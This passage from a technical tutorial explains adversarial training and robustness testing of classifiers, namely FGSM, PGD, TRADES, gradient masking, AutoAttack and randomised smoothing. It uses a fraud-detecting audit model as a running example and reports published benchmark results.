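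The clean step increases the sum of the absolute weights from 3.50 to 3.58, whereas the adversarial step reduces it to 3.45. The smallest ε that lets the entry escape detection is the margin divided by this sum. It rises from 0.14 to 0.21 after the clean step and to 0.25 after the adversarial step. Halving every weight and the constant would not change this ε, because it would halve both the margin and the sum. The model becomes more resistant by reaching the same margin with smaller weights, which means relying less on features that the manipulator can cancel out.

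Developers often discourage large weights by adding a penalty directly to the loss, a technique called weight decay. The adversarial term differs because its penalty fades once the model is confidently right. At a margin of 0.5, the attack adds 0.324 to the entry's loss, but at a margin of 5 it would add only 0.007. Ordinary weight decay penalises the weights equally in both cases. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, adversarial training worked well at an ε of 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with an error rate above 5 percent on its training data. Adversarial training also worsens the fit if a model is too simple to fit the clean data.

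### Mixed batches

Kurakin and colleagues replace some of the examples in each batch with adversarial versions and leave the rest clean. Their loss for a batch of m examples, k of them adversarial, is

[ sum of clean losses + λ × sum of adversarial losses ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" used batches of 32 examples, 16 of them adversarial, and multiplied the loss on each adversarial example by λ = 0.3. The adversarial examples therefore carried only 4.8/20.8, or 23 percent, of the total weight. A developer who copied the "half and half" mixture without λ would give them 50 percent, more than twice as much.

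Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network trained at a single ε resisted only changes of that size, so they drew a new ε at random for each example. They didn't use FGSM for their main results because it uses the correct label to calculate its change, and a network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. One network trained with FGSM classified 76.6 percent of clean photos correctly, but 88.7 percent of FGSM photos at an ε of 8/255. They call this effect label leaking, and avoided it with a one-step attack towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which doesn't require the correct label.

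A batch can also mix attacks of different strengths. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) starts with weak attacks and moves on to stronger ones, and reports that models become less robust to the weak attacks along the way. To counter this, it fills each batch with equal numbers of examples from every strength used so far, from zero attack steps (clean examples) up to the current maximum.

### Replacing every clean example

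The method of Mądry and colleagues isn't a mixture. They replace every example in the batch with its PGD version, so the training loss for each example is just

L(θ, x + PGD change, y)

For the fraudulent entry, this is the full 0.798. Clean examples affect the result only as the starting material for attacks.

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) kept PGD but restored the clean examples, weighting the two losses equally. They report that this mixture performed better than the pure min-max objective and helped preserve clean accuracy. On handwritten digits, the mixture gave 93.2 percent robust accuracy at an ε of 0.3, the same as Mądry and colleagues had obtained without clean examples under an attack with the same settings. On ImageNet, its robust accuracy was only 3.9 percent.

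### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from two different ways in which a model can fail under attack:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any manipulation. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are within ε of the decision boundary, so an allowed change can alter the answer. Suppose a model misses 8 of 100 fraudulent invoices as submitted, and allowed changes could hide another 25. Its natural error on these invoices is 8 percent and its boundary error is 25 percent. Its robust error is the sum of the two, 33 percent. The entry in the fraud example counts toward boundary error, because the model flags it but a change of 0.14 is enough to hide it.

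Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the probabilities that the model gives for the clean input, and x′ is any input within the perturbation set. The first term is the clean loss. The second penalises differences between the model's outputs for the clean input and for x′, and β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, sets its weight. With β at 1, the second term for the fraudulent entry is 0.723 and the total is 1.197. The second term would be 0.663 even if the manipulation had no effect, because the loss used here penalises uncertainty as well as change. The manipulation therefore adds only 0.060.

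Zhang and colleagues start the attack in TRADES by adding a tiny random change to the clean input. Without this change, the model would give identical answers for the clean and attacked inputs and the gradient would be zero, so the search would never move.

The second term compares the model's answers only with each other. If the model wrongly clears a false invoice, this term encourages it to clear similar invoices too, and only the clean loss trains it to correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can also apply the term to unlabelled data, which could be useful in accounting, where few records have labels. This would make the model's answers steadier, but they could still be wrong.

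Zhang and colleagues tested several recipes on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of PGD and an ε of 0.031:

| Training recipe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial loss, after Kurakin and colleagues | 85.3% | 45.9% |
| PGD examples only, after Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |

TRADES performed much better than the method of Mądry and colleagues, although the developers of TRADES ran the comparison. A later test in *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) found a smaller gap. When every test input was adversarial, robust accuracy was 47.0 percent for TRADES and 44.1 percent for the Mądry method.

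### Mixed or purely adversarial?

In the table's comparison, PGD training does better than the mixture on both measures, so keeping clean examples in the batch doesn't guarantee better clean accuracy. Other direct comparisons differ on how much the mixture matters.

Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of adversarial examples in batches of 32 on ImageNet, and tested the networks with the same one-step attack they had trained on:

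| Adversarial examples per batch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Including four adversarial examples per batch gave most of the benefit without lowering accuracy on clean examples, and going beyond 16 added almost nothing. But these results are for a weak attack. When the attack took many steps at the same ε, a network trained with the half-and-half mixture got only 1.5 percent right.

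*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) also used ImageNet, but reported a very different result under a much stronger test. The models were trained with 30 steps of PGD and tested with 2,000. Weighting clean and adversarial photos equally in training gave 20.9 percent robust accuracy. Removing some of the clean photos raised it, and removing all of them raised it to 39.2 percent. Accuracy kept falling as the test attack took more steps if the training batches included clean photos, but levelled off if they did not.

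Most of that gap came from batch normalisation. Clean and adversarial photos produce different averages inside the network, and a single set of averages fits neither group well. When Xie and Yuille kept separate averages for the two groups, the mixture reached 38.3 percent, almost as high as purely adversarial training. With the averages for clean photos, the same network had 79.3 percent clean accuracy, slightly above an ordinary network's 78.9 percent. Nobody can tell in advance which photos are adversarial, so a user has to pick one set of averages for all photos and can't get both results. An audit model without batch normalisation, such as the linear fraud model, wouldn't have this problem.

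*NoiLIn* (2021), which tested a method that adds label noise to adversarial training, found a clearer trade-off on a smaller network. Mixed batches gave consistently higher clean accuracy than fully adversarial batches but significantly lower robust accuracy, and the paper recommends training only on adversarial examples when robustness is the priority. For text classifiers, *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) found that generating adversarial versions of more of the training data didn't necessarily make the model more robust.

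Mixing in only a small share of manipulated examples has little effect on clean error but gives little protection. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) attacked each training photo with a set probability. Raising that probability from 0 to 10 percent reduced the error rate under FGSM from 92.7 to 86.1 percent and clean error from 37.6 to 37.2 percent. At 20 percent, FGSM error was still 82.3 percent and clean error had risen to 38.7 percent.

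### Choosing the weight

The case for a small adversarial weight is strongest when manipulation is rare and mistakes on ordinary inputs do serious harm. The returns from a larger weight can diminish quickly. When Zhang and colleagues tested TRADES on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, raising the weight, β, from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5 to 44.7 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3 to 87.0 percent. Raising β further to 5 added only 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points. On handwritten digits, an easier task, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

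If a share q of inputs is manipulated, expected accuracy is (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy. Raising β from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 therefore improves expected accuracy only if more than 47 percent of inputs are manipulated. *One Stone, Two Birds* reports a similar crossover between two training methods. With 10 percent of test inputs adversarial, the method of Mądry and colleagues scored 71.9 percent and TRADES 70.3 percent, but TRADES scored higher once the adversarial share passed a point between 40 and 50 percent.

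Few ledgers will have anything like that share of manipulated entries, so the formula seems to favour a small weight for audit models. But it counts all mistakes equally, and a missed fraud may cost far more than an unnecessary check. Among fraudulent entries alone, the share that someone has disguised could also easily exceed one half. A developer should therefore estimate q separately for fraudulent entries, then weigh the extra frauds caught against the extra false alarms.

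To make this choice, the developer has to attack a validation set, which is data held back from training for comparing models. If Zhang and colleagues had chosen β by clean accuracy alone, they would have picked 0.1, the least robust setting they tried. Goodfellow and colleagues had a similar problem when deciding how long to train. The error on clean validation digits had stopped changing, but the error on adversarial ones had not, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40 steps of PGD during each pass through the data, and keeps the version of the model with the highest robust accuracy.

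The developer of an audit model could train one version for each candidate weight and attack the validation records separately for each version, preferably with more steps and random starts than in training. Reusing one set of altered records would favour versions that differ from the one the records were made to fool. The developer would then set each version's threshold so that all versions flag the same number of entries, and count the frauds each one misses with and without manipulation. A final test needs different records because the developer has already used the validation set to choose a version.

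Developers may also not need to weight every record equally. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Alignment* that changing the strength of the attack on training examples near the decision boundary has minimal effect on robustness. If the same holds for audit models, developers could use weaker attacks on borderline records, which might recover some clean accuracy without losing much protection.

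## What Madry et al. did and found

In 2016 it was unclear whether training on multi-step attacks would work. Kurakin and colleagues had tried it on ImageNet and gained no robustness, while accuracy on clean photos fell significantly. They thought much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues posted their paper in June 2017 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. They used two datasets of much smaller images to test whether PGD finds changes close to the worst allowed, and whether a network can learn to withstand them.

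The first set was MNIST, handwritten digits in images 28 pixels square. The network had two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the training attack took 40 steps of 0.01. The second set was CIFAR-10, the small colour photos from the earlier sections. The network was a ResNet, a deeper design with connections that skip layers. Each pixel could change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the training attack took seven steps of 2.

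### Looking for a worse change

PGD stops making progress when it reaches a local maximum, a point from which no small step raises the loss. The perturbation set around a picture may contain many local maxima, and one could be far higher than the rest. To check for this, Madry et al. took five test pictures from each data set and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points until the loss levelled off. They did this for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

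For each picture and network, the final losses clustered tightly, and none of the 100,000 was far above the others. But the searches ended at different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the set. On a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

On these networks, almost any starting point gave nearly the same result, unlike in the curved example with one feature, where about 24 percent of random starts led to a much lower loss than the peak.

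Adversarial training also lowered the losses that PGD could reach. In plots of 20 PGD runs on one image of a digit, the loss axis extends to about 150 for the ordinary network but only to about 5 for the adversarially trained one.

### The first-order conjecture

A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss, which gives the slope at a point but not how the slope changes. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the clustering that no first-order attack would find significantly higher losses than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every attack that relies on gradients alone.

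They had two further reasons for believing this. Their trained networks withstood several attacks that they hadn't trained on. And almost all optimisation in machine learning uses gradients, so an attacker limited to gradients still has most of the practical tools. They compared this limit on attackers to the usual assumption in cryptography that a code-breaker has limited computing time.

This evidence is not a proof. The study of 100,000 starts covered only ten pictures, and even that many starts can miss a much worse maximum when a picture has hundreds of pixels. For example, such a maximum might be reachable only from a region that spans 98.5 percent of each pixel's allowed range. With 784 pixels, that region makes up 0.985^784, or about seven millionths, of the set of allowed inputs. There would be about a 50 percent chance that all 100,000 random starts missed it.

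Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated maxima of this kind may exist, but argue that first-order attacks would have trouble finding them. The example partly supports them, because an attacker who picks starting points at random would usually miss the region too. But an attacker with a better way of choosing starting points might find it, and the conjecture doesn't cover attacks that don't use gradients.

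An attacker doesn't need the model's parameters to use a first-order attack. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can query a model can estimate its gradient from small changes to the input. To do this with an audit model, the attacker would need to see the score for each altered record. A supplier who learns only whether the customer paid an invoice would find the gradient much harder to estimate.

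### Handwritten digits

An ordinary network got 99.2 percent of clean digits right, but only 6.4 percent under FGSM. Mądry and colleagues report these results for the adversarially trained network, with ε at 0.3 throughout:

| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, as in training | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
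| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The network had an error rate of 10.7 percent under the strongest attack and 6.8 percent under the attack used in training. A developer who tested only with the training attack would have missed more than a third of the errors.

Twenty starts did more damage than one, although the final losses were similar. A small difference in loss can change the model's answer. In the two-class fraud model, the dividing line is at a loss of 0.693, so the model flags a fraudulent entry if its loss is 0.68 and clears it if the loss is 0.70. One run of PGD may therefore not be enough for a test, even when the final losses cluster.

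The attacks that Mądry and colleagues hadn't used in training lowered accuracy less than the strongest PGD attack did. Accuracy was 92.7 percent when PGD pushed each digit towards a chosen wrong answer, and 94.0 percent when it directly reduced the gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong answers.

The digit network was small enough for the researchers to inspect its parameters. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. The first layer had become a set of thresholds that output zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. If a threshold is at 0.5, for example, it still outputs zero for a manipulated black pixel, which can rise only from 0 to 0.3. When Mądry and colleagues built thresholds and the other features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test picture.

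The thresholds might also explain why accuracy fell sharply just beyond an ε of 0.3, since training may have tuned them to that exact limit. They suit handwritten digits because most pixels are close to black or white. Payment amounts and dates don't cluster at two extremes in this way, so an audit model would probably need another way to resist manipulation. The results on digits are little evidence of whether it could find one.

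### Colour photographs

The photos were much harder. The table shows how three versions of the same wide network performed on all 10,000 test photos, with ε at 8:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The PGD-trained network got 50.0 percent right against PGD with seven steps, as in training, and 45.8 percent right with 20 steps. It got 46.8 percent right against a 30-step version that used the gap between the network's scores as the loss.

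PGD training raised accuracy under the strongest attack by more than 42 percentage points, but the network still got more than half of the attacked photos wrong. Mądry and colleagues called its robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". Later methods have done much better. In April 2026, the top entry for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, classified 73.7 percent of photos correctly under attack.

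Mądry and colleagues report that both the digit network and the wide photo network reached 100 percent accuracy on their training pictures under PGD. The photo network scored low on test photos because its resistance to manipulation often didn't extend to pictures it hadn't trained on. The same problem could be severe for an audit model trained on a few dozen known frauds, so its developer would need to measure robustness on frauds the model hasn't seen.

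### Why FGSM training failed

The network trained on FGSM examples did better on photos attacked with FGSM than on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack makes photos harder to classify. Under PGD, it got every photo wrong. Adding a small random change to the photos before applying FGSM, a variation meant to strengthen the attack, didn't reveal the problem either, because accuracy was still 95.0 percent.

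The cause is label leaking, in which a network infers the correct label from the change FGSM makes. Kurakin and colleagues had found this effect on ImageNet, and it could also happen with accounting records. In the linear fraud model, FGSM always lowers the first feature of a fraudulent entry by 0.2 and raises that of a genuine entry by 0.2. Suppose that in real records this feature is always a multiple of 0.5. A value of 0.3 could come only from an altered fraudulent entry, and a value of 0.7 only from an altered genuine one. A more flexible model could learn this pattern and classify every such example correctly without learning anything about fraud. A fraudster who lowered the feature by 0.1 instead might get past it.

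Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the model is right when the attack uses the true label but wrong when it doesn't. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network leaked 79 of 10,000 labels at an ε of 0.3. The leak had gone unnoticed because the attack caused far more than 79 errors. The effect disappeared under attacks with many steps, probably because their changes are more varied and harder to predict.

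The training loss did not reveal that the wide FGSM-trained network was vulnerable to stronger attacks. The network's average loss on the attacked photos it was trained on was 0.00557, about a quarter of the PGD-trained network's 0.0218. A low loss on adversarial examples is evidence of robustness only if the attack that made them is strong.

FGSM can be a reasonable attack to train against when ε is small. Mądry and colleagues note that the loss is then often close to linear within the set of allowed changes, in which case FGSM finds nearly the same changes as PGD.

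### Network size

A network needs more capacity (roughly, more units and weights) to resist manipulation than to classify clean pictures. Suppose each record is a point on a chart of two features, and a straight line separates the fraudulent points from the genuine ones. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, an attacker can move each point anywhere within a square with sides of 2ε. The line may cut through some of these squares, and a robust model then needs a boundary that bends around them.

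To test this on digits, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every picture. Larger networks learned to classify the attacked digits, and their loss on those digits fell as network size increased.

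A model that always gives the same answer is useless, but it is immune to manipulation. If it gives each of ten equally common digits a probability of 10 percent, its loss is 2.30 under any attack. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.30 by using the picture, training will tend to make it ignore the picture.

An audit model could be more likely to learn to give every input the same prediction. If 1.5 percent of postings are bad, a model that gives every posting a 1.5 percent chance of being bad has an average loss of only 0.078, however the postings are manipulated. It would also flag nothing at a threshold of one half. Mądry and colleagues didn't test data with classes this unequal, but a developer should check that an adversarially trained model still separates bad records from good ones.

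On CIFAR-10, they compared the standard ResNet with a version that had ten times as many filters in most layers:

| PGD-trained network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Loss on attacked training photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.4% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| Wide | 87.3% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The extra width cut the loss on attacked training photos from 1.11 to 0.0218, which corresponds to raising the probability given to the right class from about 33 percent to about 98 percent. Yet robust accuracy on test photos rose by only 2.1 points, while clean accuracy rose by 7.9. Mądry and colleagues plausibly expected still larger networks to improve robustness further. Since the wide network already fitted its training photos almost perfectly, any further gain had to come from generalising better to new ones.

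Widening the network also helped a little without adversarial training, raising accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 0.8 to 3.5 percent. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues had found that adversarially trained networks became steadily more robust to one-step attacks as they grew, but ordinary networks were most robust at an intermediate size.

### Transfer attacks

Mądry and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, in which the attacker does not have full access to the network. The most damaging one reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy on digits to 95.4 percent, compared with 89.3 percent under the strongest attack with full access.

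For photos, the result depended heavily on how the substitute had been trained. These are the accuracies of wide networks on examples made by seven steps of PGD against an independently trained substitute:

| Network under attack | Ordinary substitute | PGD-trained substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| PGD-trained | 86.0% | 64.2% |

The ordinary substitute was almost useless against the PGD-trained network, which had 87.3 percent accuracy on clean photos, but the PGD-trained substitute was much more effective. If audit models behave similarly, an employee who exports a ledger to build a substitute could make a more effective one by learning that the auditor used adversarial training and doing the same. Keeping the training method secret might help, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

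The table also shows that PGD doesn't always find the worst case, even with full access to the gradients. Ordinary wide networks got 3.5 percent of photos right under 20 steps of PGD with full access, but none under the transfer attack. Both attacks had the same ε, so the one with full access evidently missed some changes that would have worked. However, an ordinary network is a poor guide to how PGD performs on a robust one.

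Mądry and colleagues concluded that larger networks are less vulnerable to transfer attacks, with a few exceptions. Among PGD-trained photo networks, accuracy on examples from a copy with the same design rose from 57.7 percent for the standard width to 64.2 percent for the wide one. Accuracy also rose for ordinary digit networks, from 26.0 to 35.0 percent, when the researchers doubled the number of filters, but it fell for ordinary photo networks, from 6.6 percent to zero. Size seems to help most reliably when combined with PGD training.

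### The published claims and the open challenge

Mądry and colleagues wrote in the 2017 version's abstract of a security guarantee "that would protect against any adversary", but in the published abstract they limited this to "a well-defined class of adversaries". The guarantee also depends on the true worst case, which PGD may miss, so the robust accuracies of 89.3 and 45.8 percent are upper limits that a better attack could lower.

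The experiments established that training against a multi-step attack could work. On both data sets, the networks kept much of their accuracy under PGD, even when the attack used more steps than in training. Earlier researchers had used the same min-max objective but trained against attacks similar to FGSM. Mądry and colleagues did not claim to have solved the problem for photos, and they tested no text or accounting records. They later corrected a claim about ℓ2 changes to digits, after other researchers found that tests with PGD had overestimated the network's resistance.

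They couldn't prove that their networks were robust, so they invited other people to attack the networks. In *MNIST challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released the training code and the network's design but kept its parameters secret. Entrants had to submit altered versions of all 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The organisers' own best transfer attack had reduced the network's accuracy to 96.1 percent. An outside team reduced it to 92.8 percent using a neural network that generates adversarial examples, and another entrant reduced it to 93.5 percent by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies.

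The organisers then released the parameters, and later attacks with full access lowered accuracy from 89.6 percent in November 2017 to 88.0 percent in August 2021. For the matching photo contest, *CIFAR10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists no outside transfer attack that beat the organisers' own, which reduced accuracy to 63.4 percent. With the parameters public, accuracy fell from 47.0 percent in December 2017 to 44.7 percent in August 2018.

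## Testing whether the resistance is real

When an attack fails to fool a model, either no allowed change works or the attack missed one that does. Measured robust accuracy counts both cases as successes for the model, so the true figure can be lower but not higher. Suppose PGD hides 30 of 100 false invoices from an audit model, and a second attack hides 25, including 10 that PGD couldn't hide. Measured robust accuracy is 70 percent under PGD and 75 percent under the second attack. But the two attacks together hide 40 invoices, so the true figure is at most 60 percent.

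Random changes are a much weaker test than worst-case ones. With ε at 0.2, the worst change in the ℓ∞ set always hides the fraudulent entry from the linear fraud model of the earlier sections, but only one in 48 changes picked at random from that set does. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the chance of surviving a random change "probabilistic robustness". They compared 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved both this and worst-case robustness. Training aimed at random changes gave better clean accuracy but somewhat lower worst-case robustness.

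### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a failure in which a model seems robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. It can happen by accident, for example if a developer multiplies the fraud model's weights and constant by 100. The fraudulent entry's logit rises from 0.5 to 50, but every decision stays the same, and a change of just over 0.14 to each feature still hides the entry. The probability of fraud is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. This makes the gradient of the loss zero, so FGSM leaves the entry unchanged. A tester who used the gradient of the logit instead would still find the change that hides the entry.

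*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause this. Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Decision trees also lack a useful gradient, because their output stays flat and then jumps. Other defences add randomness, so a gradient calculated for one random draw is wrong for the next. The third kind repeats a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

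They also list signs that an attack is failing for this reason:

- One-step attacks do more damage than many-step attacks. An attack with many steps should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more.
- Accuracy stays above zero when ε is unlimited. With no limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
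- A much larger ε doesn't make the attack much more successful.
- Trying 100,000 or more random points turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

Athalye and colleagues warn that these checks may not catch every case, so a model can pass all five and still have weaknesses that nobody has found.

### Defences that broke

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference. The developers of all nine claimed resistance to white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's developers had set.

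One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.031. In their own tests, a transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67 percent, which was a warning sign because their white-box attack had done less damage. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when running the model but replaced it with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. They explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and couldn't withstand a stronger one.

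Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its developers had said that an attack over a larger set of random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

Only two of the defences didn't rely on masking. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy under attack at 47 percent on CIFAR-10, and they could not disprove any of the claims made for it. The other, a variant of adversarial training, was much weaker, with about 15 percent accuracy at half the ε.

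Athalye and colleagues urged developers to use adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the finished defence. Many did, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A developer's failure to break their own model is therefore weak evidence that it resists attack, even if they made an honest attempt.

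### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a standard test that didn't depend on the tester's skill. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as correctly classified only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD with the standard loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, again trying nine wrong classes.
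- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries to the model.

The DLR loss deals with the scaling problem in the fraud example. If z stands for the model's scores, it is

DLR = −(z for the right class − highest other z) / (highest z − third-highest z)

If a model gives three classes scores of 4, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −1/3. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the DLR loss unchanged but raises the probability of the correct class from 0.71 to almost exactly 1, where the gradient of the standard loss is almost zero. One image classifier in Croce and Hein's tests seemed to keep 79.7 percent accuracy when Auto-PGD used the standard loss, but its accuracy was only 41.2 percent when the attack used the DLR loss.

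None of the four attacks is reliable alone. Auto-PGD with the standard loss overestimated one model's robust accuracy by 89 points compared with the best of the other attacks. The largest overestimates for the others were 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and almost 12 for the DLR version of Auto-PGD, the most reliable of the four.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for every model but one, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 points. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation.

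### What the new attacks did to Madry et al.'s networks

The networks that Mądry and colleagues released for their public challenges lost far less:

| Attack | Digits, ε = 0.3 | Photos, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reported figure | 89.6% | 47.0% |
| Auto-PGD, standard loss | 90.6% | 44.8% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 90.6% | 44.3% |
| FAB | 93.7% | 44.8% |
| Square Attack | 88.6% | 53.1% |
| All four combined | 88.5% | 44.0% |

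Several entrants to Madry and colleagues' public challenge on digits did better than AutoAttack, but most of the drop in accuracy came from using ordinary PGD more thoroughly. On the leaderboard, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 92.5 percent when run once and to 89.6 percent with 50 random starts. New attacks over almost four years then lowered it by only another 1.6 points. This fits the conjecture that other gradient attacks wouldn't find much more damaging input changes than PGD does, at least on these networks.

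The digit network does show one of the warning signs, however, because Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, lowered its accuracy more than any of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. The same was true for seven of the other eight digit networks that Croce and Hein tested. A likely reason in this case is that the network had learned thresholds for its pixels. A pixel below its threshold has a gradient of zero, so a gradient attack can't detect that raising the pixel further might help. The effect is only about two percentage points, but a tester who used gradients alone would have missed it.

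AutoAttack also gives an upper limit on accuracy under attack. RobustBench lists a model that adds an extra operation to the leading adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, the modified network scored 75.3 percent, compared with 73.7 percent for the original. An attack that used a substitute gradient for the extra operation, as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding, reduced the modified network's score to 73.1 percent, eliminating the apparent improvement.

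### Looking beyond one ε

A test at a fixed ε records only whether each attack succeeded. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that fools the model. For the entry in the fraud example, the size of that change is about 0.14 under ℓ∞. A tester who has this size for every test input can calculate robust accuracy at any ε.

Suppose two audit models each flag the same four frauds. The smallest changes that hide them are 0.05, 0.14, 0.22 and 0.40 for model A, and 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.16 for model B. At an ε of 0.1, A still flags three of the frauds and B flags all four. At 0.2, A flags two and B flags none. A developer who tested only at 0.1 would choose B, which is the worse model if fraudsters can make changes as large as 0.2.

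Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that this happens with real models when they tested 30 robust image classifiers on 1,000 pictures each. Under ℓ2, one CIFAR-10 model kept 71.1 percent accuracy at the customary ε of 0.5, compared with 58.9 percent for another, but their order reversed at larger ε. When the researchers varied ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. They observed only one such reversal under ℓ∞ beyond the customary limit, so rankings may be steadier there.

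Scionis and colleagues also combined several minimum-norm attacks into ensembles with a fixed number of queries, and compared these with AutoAttack on 13 models they hadn't used in designing the ensembles. Under ℓ2, the ensembles were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13, and the largest lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. For one ImageNet model, robust accuracy fell from 20.3 to 15.5 percent. Under ℓ∞ at the customary ε, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 points on average. All the attacks in the ensembles use gradients, so the researchers accept that the ensembles can't properly test a model that masks its gradients.

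More queries can only lower a model's curve. Scionis and colleagues therefore suggest that if an attack with few queries already puts a new model below an established one at every ε, the developer can reject the new model without running an attack with more queries. This saves time, but the established model's curve is also only an upper limit, and a better attack might lower it below the new model's.

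### Proof instead of testing

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's answer to a particular input. Certificates give a lower limit on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper limit. For the linear fraud model, the same formula gives both limits because the worst change is known exactly. For neural networks, the two limits usually differ. The digit network that held up best in Croce and Hein's tests got 94.0 percent right under AutoAttack, and its developers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.3 percent, so the true value lies between the two.

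Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in 2019, produces certificates for almost any classifier. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to every feature of each copy, and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). The answer stays the same for any change with an ℓ2 size below

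R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

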